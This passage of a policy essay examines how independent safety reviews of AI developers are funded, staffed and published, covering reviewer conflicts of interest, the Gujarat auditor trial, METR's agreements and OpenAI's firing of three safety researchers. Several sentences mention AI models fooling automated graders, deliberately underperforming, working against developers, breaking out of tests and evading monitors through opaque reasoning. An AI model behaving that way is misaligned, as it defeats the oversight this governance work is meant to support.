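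Individual reviewers also have interests that rules about fees can't address. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that reviewers may own shares in a former employer that they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for the company they are reviewing.

Donations also create the opposite risk. Donors who worry about AI may be more impressed by alarming findings than by reassuring ones, so a reviewer who depends on them has some reason to exaggerate. Companies rarely seem to make this complaint in public, but it would be fair. The Senate committee made much the same complaint about Team B.

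### A small model of when candour pays

The numbers in this model are illustrative. Suppose a reviewer has found something serious and can either report it candidly or soften it. A candid report raises the chance of losing future work by d, and that work is worth V to the reviewer, so candour has an expected cost of d × V. If the reviewer softens the report, there is a probability q that someone later exposes this, which would cost the reviewer L in reputation, lawsuits and lost clients. Softening therefore has an expected cost of q × L. A reviewer who cares only about its own position will be candid if

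q × L > d × V.

Suppose future work from the company is worth $2 million to a reviewer, and a candid report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. Candour then has an expected cost of $800,000. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the reviewer $10 million, softening has an expected cost of $500,000, so the reviewer does better to soften. If someone other than the company decided who got the next contract, candour might raise the chance of losing it by only 5 points. Its expected cost would then be $100,000, and the reviewer would do better to be candid. The two choices cost the same when candour raises the chance of losing the work by 25 points.

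For an unpaid reviewer, V is the value of continued access. This value isn't recorded as a payment, but it may well be larger than the fee the reviewer would have been paid.

Real reviewers also care about the truth. In the first example, a reviewer who would give up $300,000 or more to avoid misleading readers would still write the candid report, and many people in AI safety have presumably given up more than that in salary to do this work. The model therefore overestimates how often reviewers will soften their reports. But the company helps choose the reviewer, and over several rounds it can keep those who care a little less about the truth.

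A reviewer can also soften a report in small ways, such as dropping an example, moving a finding to an appendix, or writing "may" where the evidence supports "does". The chance that anyone will expose one of these changes is close to zero, so in the model a reviewer almost never gains by being candid about small things, even when exposure of an outright lie would be ruinous. Heavy penalties will not help much with this. They may not help much with small nonprofits anyway, because an organisation with $3 million in the bank cannot lose $10 million. Making softening easier to detect, or having someone other than the company award the next contract, looks more promising.

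### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised trial of both changes in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required industrial plants that might pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditor's report went to the state regulator.

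The economists worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. These plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, so the auditors knew that their figures might be checked. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the figures had been. The remaining plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

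Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new rules also polluted about 0.21 standard deviations less, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

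In the model's terms, random assignment and the central fund cut d, and the repeat measurements raised q. The plants got these changes as a package, so the trial doesn't show clearly how much each contributed. A commissioner who sets up a central fund without the checking should expect a smaller effect, possibly a much smaller one.

The result applies only partly to AI companies. Two teams can measure the same chimney and compare figures, but nobody can measure whether a model would have turned against its developer in conditions that never arose. A second team could recheck other claims in a safety plan, for example by rerunning a test from the same saved copy of the model or checking that the company stores its weights on the systems it named. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent analysis of how good the audits and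 auditors are. One way to do this would be to repeat a random sample of each reviewer's checks.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Perhaps five or six AI developers are worth reviewing in this depth, and not many more organisations can review them. Random assignment among so few would soon send the same reviewer from one company to its closest competitor, and both companies would worry about their secrets. More important, the law required the plants to submit to an audit, whereas an AI company that disliked the new rules could decline to take part.

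### What METR conceded to get four companies to take part

METR ran into this last problem in early 2026, when it persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to join a pilot review of how they used AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the terms. The four companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. They had no right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. This was a real improvement for METR, which had previously needed company approval for some reports.

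In return, any company could silently withdraw from the pilot, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR noted a redaction only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says these changes removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims.

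METR writes that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot as well as smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

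Few organisations would publish such a list about themselves, and METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so the list is good evidence that the pressure exists even when no fee is involved. It is weaker evidence of how much the pressure mattered, since METR was assessing its own decisions. Each concession is defensible by itself, and any careful editor would cut a claim that is both shaky and marginal. But leaving out comparisons probably did some harm, because a company whose monitoring is publicly shown to be worse than its rivals' has a strong reason to improve it.

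Letting companies leave silently seems the hardest concession to defend. The report covers four companies, and readers can't know whether a fifth started the process, saw what METR was finding and left. A company that stays can also use the option to leave as an unspoken threat. METR could have removed most of this problem by announcing the participants on the first day, though some might then have refused to start.

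### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded reviewer. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. CNBC quotes the company as explaining that the work is urgent and that there is no settled system yet for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic added that it thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

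Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded reviewers should not have other significant business with the labs they assess.

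The letter-writers' argument is right, though they may have an interest in making it, since a rule like that would exclude a large competitor. In the model, V for Accenture includes whatever it expects to earn from the joint business, which could be far more than the review fee. A harsh report could put all of those earnings at risk, even if its writers never discuss it with the people who sell the consulting.

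Accenture's size may make it somewhat more independent, since losing Anthropic would hurt it less than losing OpenAI would hurt a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff, and it has a bigger reputation to protect. But Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, which it audited while also earning millions from it in consulting fees. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but had broken away before Enron collapsed.) Nothing public suggests that Accenture has softened anything at Anthropic, but if it reports good news, outsiders will have no easy way to tell whether the report is accurate.

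### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR, which was conducting the outside inquiry. Hindustan Times reports that he had argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while OpenAI's vice president for research and safety wanted to be sure outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property.

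In OpenAI's account, events began with a leak on 1 September, when the news site The Information published a story about the design of Astra, the company's newest model. OpenAI opened an investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had contracted to help analyse the records of the break-in. A week later OpenAI fired all three. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement of 9 October in which the company's research leaders repeated that the three had broken its policies. They added that the investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the three had described in public, and that the decisions "were not about raising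 safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him orally it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal he shared, which was about keeping models' reasoning visible to humans. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove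 that access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company did not have a problem with the access itself, which makes its reason for dismissing her harder to understand.

Outsiders cannot settle this from what the two sides have published, and OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it cannot properly release. Someone setting up a review doesn't need to settle it, because the review depends on what the remaining staff now believe. They know that the person whose job was to talk to the reviewer lost that job, reportedly over how he did it, and OpenAI has not publicly explained which conversations it objected to. Even an employee who trusts the company entirely might decide to say less to a reviewer.

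The three wrote to OpenAI's leadership afterwards, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes their request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the company eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They also asked its chief executive to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. No reply seems to have been made public. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers also cited a New York Times account of two employees who warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. If that account is right, a reviewer free to talk to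 those two could have learned of the weakness in time for it to be fixed.

Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut off METR, but OpenAI included METR among the four reviewers it announced on 16 November. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Employees on the company's lists of pre-approved contacts now know that they may talk to reviewers, which is a limited improvement. The lists don't help a worried engineer whom no reviewer would think to name.

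### How financial auditing handles the same problem

Listed companies in the United States choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. After Enron collapsed, Congress kept this arrangement but added rules, mostly in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of directors who are independent of management must hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The auditing firm may not sell the same client certain other services, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial systems. The partner who leads the audit must hand over the role after five years. If someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors and is funded by a compulsory levy, mainly on listed companies.

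The rule most useful to a safety reviewer is a more modest one about disclosure. When a listed company changes its auditor, Item 4.01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K requires it to file a public notice within four business days. The company must disclose whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it, and whether the auditor's reports for the past two years contained an adverse or qualified opinion. It must also describe any disagreement in that period, or since, about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if left unresolved. The company then asks the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and files the letter publicly. It must also disclose whether it has authorised the former auditor to answer the new one's questions about any disagreement, and explain any limit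 it has set.

The company can still dismiss its auditor, but not quietly. An awkward dismissal now hurts the company somewhat with investors, so an auditor can be a little more confident that it won't lose the client by being candid. If it is dismissed anyway, it has an official chance to give its side. But an auditor that gave way early has no disagreement to disclose, so the rule works best for auditors that are already fairly willing to stand up to a client.

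The rule covers only the accountants who audit a listed company's books, so it does not apply if Anthropic replaces Accenture with another reviewer of its models.

### Which remedies a contract can supply

In the most ambitious proposal, Koivula and Tlaie suggest that leading AI companies each put about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which came to between $10 million and $50 million per company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would both select and pay the reviewers. METR alone raised more in six months than any one company would contribute, so companies of this size could easily afford the reviews. But they could stop contributing, or keep contributing and refuse to let a particular reviewer in. Paying several years' contributions in advance could reduce the first risk.

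Koivula and Tlaie also want reviewers to rotate after a set period. Rotation stops a reviewer from growing comfortable with one client, but a new team may need months to learn how a company's systems work, and the models may change completely meanwhile. For now, a single fixed term of perhaps two years seems better. The company could end it early only for a listed cause, such as a breach of security, and with an outside arbitrator's agreement. If the company decides on renewal, a fixed term helps less towards its end, because the reviewer then has the next contract to think about. The agreement should rule out renewal or give the decision to someone else.

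| Remedy | How it changes the reviewer's position | Where it fails | Contract or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | No single company controls the fee | A company can stop paying or refuse access | A contract can commit money for some years. Making every developer pay needs a law |
| Assignment by a third party | A harsh report no longer decides who gets the next job | Few qualified reviewers exist, and companies fear for their secrets | A contract works for a willing company. Stopping it from rejecting everyone needs a law |
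| A fixed term | The company cannot easily dismiss a reviewer during the term | Pressure returns as renewal approaches | Contract |
| A ban on other business | The reviewer has less to lose | It excludes some large firms that could do the work | Contract, though a law could apply it to everyone |
| Public notice of a change or disagreement | Dismissal costs the company something, and the reviewer can answer | It misses reviewers who gave way early | A contract can allow it. Penalties for a false notice need a law |

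An outside body should assign reviewers from a list of people the company has already vetted for security. If the company later objects to a reviewer, it should have to give that body a specific reason. This also protects the company, because it could object to a reviewer with a declared interest in finding it at fault.

A ban on other business with the company is awkward to apply to a firm that already has some. Brundage and colleagues ask for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods when people move between companies and auditors. Their paper has dozens of contributors, including several from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be bound by these rules and would also gain from any law that required audits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, so at least one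 company accepts the principle. A commissioner should always insist on disclosure. If a firm has substantial other business with the company, its report should not be the only one.

The first term to ask for is public notice, because it would place almost no burden on an honest company. The company and the reviewer would announce the review, its length and its main terms on the day it starts. If it ended early, or the company declined to renew, each would publish its reasons within a few days, and the outgoing reviewer could brief its successor. Two existing rights provide part of this. Transluce can publish what OpenAI refused it, and Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Public notice would also prevent participants from leaving a review silently, as companies could in METR's pilot.

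However, a contract protects a reviewer only to the extent that the reviewer can enforce it. If OpenAI broke such a term, Transluce could in principle sue, but it would be suing a much richer company whose goodwill it needs for its next project. By contrast, a public company that files a false notice about its accountants risks action by a regulator.

Lawmakers have begun to consider a different remedy, government licensing of reviewers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom and helped with the wording of one federal bill, told CNBC that without government oversight reviewers could become dependent on the big labs for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". He is right about the danger, but a licence alone does not remove it if the company still chooses and pays its licensed reviewer. In Gujarat, most of the plants that broke the limit passed their audits even though the state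 required the audits and received the reports.

Employees need separate protection because they are not parties to the review agreement. The company can promise in writing that anyone may speak to the reviewer about safety, list the few subjects that are off limits, and agree to give an independent director written reasons before it disciplines anyone over such a conversation. These promises would make the rules clearer and a pretext harder to defend, but they would not stop a company that had decided to fire someone, so employees also need legal protection from retaliation.

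## Getting evidence that the company treats as a trade secret

The members of Team B could read the government's secrets because the government owned them and had agreed to the review. In a safety review, the relevant secrets belong to the company being reviewed. It may withhold some of them, which limits what the reviewer can find out, and share others only if the reviewer keeps them confidential, which limits what the reviewer can prove to anyone else.

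### Classified secrets and trade secrets

American officials classify documents on the government's behalf, and the President can show them to anyone he chooses, even if the agency that wrote them objects. A reviewer with a clearance can read any document at that level of secrecy that they need for the review. Someone who leaks certain kinds of classified information can go to prison. Barack Obama's 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

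In practice, details of Team B's work leaked, and the Navy may have withheld facts about submarine detection from the intelligence agencies. But someone above the Navy could have ordered it to share them.

A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Stealing one is a crime in the United States, but a reviewer invited to read one is bound mainly by a contract, which the company usually drafts. Each company decides separately whom to admit, so a reviewer whom Anthropic trusts still has to earn OpenAI's trust.

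The two kinds of secrecy also differ in who can read the result. Team B's report was secret, but the officials who would act on it had clearances, so Team B could show them its evidence. The readers of a safety review include customers, legislators and the public, and publishing evidence for them also reveals it to the company's competitors.

No one on Team B also reviewed intelligence estimates on Moscow's behalf, but METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026.

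### Why the guarded facts bear on risk

In an update on its own security, METR (2026) puts architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category of information. Most of these would help a competitor, and most would also help someone judging whether a model is dangerous.

Evidence about training is the clearest case. If training rewards answers that merely look right to an automated grader, a model may learn to fool graders. Apollo Research wants to find out whether OpenAI's training gave models a reason to work against their developers. To do that, it needs training data and records of how OpenAI intervened, which would also be useful to a competitor.

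A model's architecture, or basic design, matters because many safety arguments depend on people reading the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. A design that let the model do more of that reasoning in internal numbers instead of in text would make it harder to monitor. Reviewers can use figures for computing power to estimate how soon a stronger model might arrive and how much work AI agents do inside the company, but those figures also reveal the company's budget and plans. Unreleased models may be more capable than anything on sale, and the company may already be using them, so tests of the public models can miss the greatest danger.

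A company has obvious reasons to keep internal incidents quiet, but knowing how many times its agents broke out of a test would hardly help a competitor build a better model. The same is true of knowing whether a monitoring system covers every agent, or how many alerts the staff never opened. A commissioner should get the company to agree at the start not to redact such facts, before anyone knows whether they are embarrassing.

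### Documents, models and conversations

METR (2025) received three kinds of non-public evidence for its review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are probably the most valuable, because staff wrote them for one another before any reviewer asked. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop leading models, points out that documents describe how a system's designers intended it to work, which may differ from how it runs.

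For models, the agreement has to specify which version the reviewer gets and what the reviewer may do to it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces an early statement about tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 by ARC, the organisation from which METR later split off. ARC said that it would need to have the final version and do some further training of its own before it could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities. OpenAI has since given some testers models with fewer safeguards and a direct view of the models' reasoning, which can show whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Outsiders without such an agreement can do much less. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that companies did not release evaluations that others could reproduce, so neither governments nor independent researchers could confirm the companies' own safety results.

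METR now asks for access to more than the model itself. According to Mother Jones, it wrote in October 2026 that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the code used for training.

Conversations are harder to specify. An engineer is unlikely to describe a manager's mistake in front of a colleague from the legal department, so interviews need to be private. Messages between staff would also be useful, because nobody wrote them for a reviewer. Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four reviewers embedded at OpenAI can read the company's internal Slack messages. Slack also contains many messages unrelated to safety, some of them personal, so a company could reasonably refuse to open all of it. Searches on agreed topics would be a sensible compromise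 if the reviewer chooses the search terms.

### The negotiations over publication

Until recently a reviewer could expect the company to demand the right to block publication of a report. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to get written approval before they publish. Under these terms, even a tester's own results are OpenAI's confidential information if they came from an unreleased model. One excerpt ends protection for most confidential information after two years, but a trade secret stays protected for as long as it remains secret. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers did publish.

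In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised reviewers better terms. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that reviewers should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some reviewers had progressed.

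Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said reviewers it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. While new reviewers learned how its models work, it reserved the right to comment on their reports and approve them. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that reviewers could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

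Reuters' sources are anonymous and may have favored one side in the negotiations, where opening demands are often tougher than the final terms. But the replies leave much of the story undisputed. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and Reuters had seen a contract that can bar reviewers from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The report is probably right about early October, though it can't show how firmly either company would have held its position.

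### Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October METR published the terms it wanted from developers. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own arrangements the next day, and Reuters describes three tiers the company is developing.

Reviewers in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report on these terms. Second-tier reviewers see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact specified information, but the reviewers can challenge its redactions in public. Third-tier reviewers have access close to an employee's and similar publication rights.

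METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content. METR says in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report will openly describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

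These terms meet much of what METR asked for. They only partly meet one request, since encouraging employees to talk, as Anthropic does, is weaker than promising that no manager will learn who said what. The exclusion of architecture could also matter a good deal if Anthropic ever changed how its models reason. METR could look for signs of such a change in the models' behaviour, but it would be safer for the company to agree to tell reviewers about any design change that makes reasoning harder to read.

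The first tier is much weaker. Anthropic has kept the right to approve SecureBio's whole report before it is published. A careless detail in a report on biological weapons could help someone build one, but that risk justifies only a right to remove dangerous details. Anthropic also says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has some reason to write a first report that Anthropic likes.

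### OpenAI's terms since November

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are based on the question each reviewer will study. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what the evaluation needs. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

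The publication terms vary. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would compromise intellectual property. Mowshowitz adds that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR can set its own priorities while studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), but only within the access that METR and OpenAI agree on.

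Anthropic gives METR broad access with a list of exceptions, while OpenAI gives reviewers a list of what they may see. Broad access is better for finding problems nobody expected, but OpenAI's list may be more useful for a narrow question about training, because it includes some of the most closely guarded material in the industry. Neither approach guarantees that anyone checks whether the company keeps its promises. Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four projects tests whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

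### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how such terms work in practice. METR carried it out with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote in their report that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

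OpenAI may have had trouble assembling its records, and it extended the visit and supplied the missing transcripts. The researchers later praised the access they ended up with. But they could ask for the transcripts only because they had noticed the gaps. If all the records of a system had been missing, they might never have known the system existed.

Before the first visit, the company should list every system that holds relevant records, with dates and the number of records in each. The reviewer can then compare what arrives with the list, and draw a random sample directly from the systems. A named executive should sign a statement that the list is complete. These steps make accidental omissions easier to spot and deliberate ones riskier, though they won't stop someone determined to deceive the reviewer.

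OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said they had also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments, and that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by their findings. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

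The authors deserve credit for disclosing that tact played some part, but the reader can't work out how much because the evidence is secret. If it were public, a reader who suspected that the authors had been too tactful could check the transcripts.

### Working for competitors at the same time

Companies worry that a reviewer's staff could take their secrets to a competitor. According to Reuters, the remedies they discussed include having company employees observe the embedded teams at work and barring reviewers embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

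Such a bar causes little trouble if it applies only to individual people, since METR can send different staff to each company. But a bar on whole organisations would quickly use up the few capable reviewers. It would also leave nobody who had seen several companies from the inside and could tell when one was well behind the rest. OpenAI announced its agreement with METR a month after Anthropic announced its own, so neither company seems to have insisted on barring the whole organisation.

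METR has tried to make the broader version unnecessary. It sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the staff working on an unreleased model know which company it comes from and can see what it produces. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. In its policy, METR also warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside knowledge.

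These measures have drawbacks. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, so the people best placed to notice a misleading public statement can't correct it in conversation. They have to wait for an official report, where the correction could be redacted. Separating teams also means fewer colleagues can check one another's work.

A company could still doubt that a small nonprofit can keep out a capable spy. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes nothing sensitive was reached in either incident. Having reviewers work on the company's premises and hardware, as METR does at Anthropic, limits how many copies of the secrets circulate. But it may put the reviewers' notes on machines the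 company controls, so the agreement should forbid the company from reading those notes.

### The company's case for secrecy

Suppose a developer has spent a year and several hundred million dollars finding a better way to train a model. Much of that money may have gone on approaches that failed. A public report that confirms which approach worked could save a competitor most of that expense, even if it leaves out all the technical detail. So a company can have a good reason to redact a sentence that looks harmless to an outsider.

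Keeping methods secret also matters for safety, because a developer with a secure lead has more freedom to delay a release, as Amodei says Anthropic did with its Mythos models. If its methods spread, it loses some of that freedom, and developers with weaker safeguards get more capable models sooner. According to the German version in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic gave a similar reason when it redacted much of the evidence behind a METR assessment in November 2026, saying that the information could advance other developers.

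Keeping some information secret protects a company's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help people exploit them. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several novel weaknesses. Publishing details of those weaknesses before OpenAI had fixed them would have been irresponsible.

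Too much disclosure could also leave a company knowing less about its own risks. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an automated summary of a 2025 METR paper, reports that METR recognised that developers might avoid looking for risks they would then have to reveal. Employees may also stop writing down their worries if they expect every private worry to be published.

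A commissioner should take these concerns seriously, but most of them are reasons to keep information from the public, and a company can show the reviewer something that stays out of the report. The fear of leaks is a reason not to show it to the reviewer, but separate teams and work on the premises reduce that risk a good deal.

The argument that disclosure would speed up competitors is also hard to check, because the company making it usually knows best how much a fact would help competitors. The argument is strongest in some of the cases where the public most needs the evidence. If a company discovered a method that made its AI far more capable within months, competitors would badly want to know about it, and so would anyone trying to decide whether the company was still in control.

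Careful wording can sometimes satisfy both sides. A report could say that a new method "more than halved" the cost of training without naming the method or giving the exact figure. The parties could also agree to release each redacted passage after a year unless the company shows that releasing it would still cause harm. Many secrets in this industry become common knowledge within a year.

### Who decides when the two sides disagree

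Even with good wording, the reviewer will sometimes think a redaction hides something the public should know. There are four main ways to settle the disagreement.

| Who has the last word | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides | The strongest protection for secrets, and a quick answer | Readers may not know that anything is missing |
| The company decides, but the reviewer may object publicly | A bad redaction costs the company some trust | Readers hear that the two disagree but can't tell who is right |
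| A neutral reader decides | Someone without a stake sees the passage and the reasons | Few people have both the expertise and the independence, and the company must agree to obey |
| A regulator receives the full text | An official body can act on evidence that stays secret | The public has to trust the regulator, and someone must have the duty or the right to send the text |

When the company alone decides what to redact, the reviewer can at least tell readers whether the redactions matter to the reviewer's conclusions, as METR did in its spring 2026 report. This helps if readers trust METR.

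The right to object publicly is a clear improvement, and METR had done something similar before Anthropic introduced its tiers. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the company's redactions, including how much they covered and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. But a reviewer can't explain a strong objection without describing the secret.

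A company can also avoid the question by leaving evidence out of its report from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that there were no specific redactions Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, which it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Any rule about redactions should therefore cover important omissions too.

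None of the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced clearly gives the decision to a neutral reader, though the idea is familiar elsewhere. American judges read disputed documents in private, and in lawsuits between competitors they can restrict secret papers to outside lawyers and experts. People who are refused a classified document by an agency can appeal to a government panel, which has often ordered at least partial release. For an AI company, the reader could be a retired judge with a technical adviser. The reader would have perhaps ten working days to decide whether the passage would give a competitor real help, and whether vaguer wording would avoid that.

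A company that redacts only for proper reasons can gain from having a neutral reader check its redactions, because otherwise it will attract suspicion that it doesn't deserve. As an invented example, suppose that readers think 30% of the passages in a report are unfavourable, and that the company redacts 80% of those and 40% of the rest. A reader who sees a redaction should then think there is a 46% chance that it hides something unfavourable. If a neutral reader allowed only redactions with a real commercial reason, and such reasons applied equally often to unfavourable passages and the rest, the chance would stay at 30%.

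Regulators in other industries routinely read trade secrets. Drug companies show the US Food and Drug Administration how they make their products, and federal officials who disclose such secrets without authorization commit a crime. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is fair for office space and access, but bank examiners report in confidence to an authority that can read everything and order changes. METR can tell the public more than an examiner can, but no such authority receives what Anthropic removes.

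A company could supply part of this voluntarily. OpenAI already works with the American and British government institutes that test AI models, and it could let reviewers send one of them the unredacted report. The institute might have no power to act on what it read, but it could at least say publicly whether the redactions changed the overall impression the report gives.

For now, a commissioner should ask for the right to object publicly and for a neutral reader with the final say, and should arrange for a third party to hold a sealed copy of the full report. If the company later publishes the withheld facts, or an accident makes them matter, someone could open the copy and check whether the company had withheld them to protect a trade secret or to protect itself.

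## Fitting the review to release dates and a fast-moving product

A reviewer who has seen the evidence still needs time to understand it. A review that has to finish before a release may not allow enough time to find serious problems, but if it takes longer, the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads the findings.

### How long reviewers get before a release

The mostly part-time panel on Soviet objectives had 105 days in 1976 to study a fairly stable subject. Soviet leaders were unlikely to change their view of nuclear war between August and December.

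METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before Anthropic released it on 22 September 2026. METR sent the model tasks over a remote connection and used five kinds of test, including one based on a contest to train a small language model quickly. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold or to judge whether the model had the goals its developers intended.

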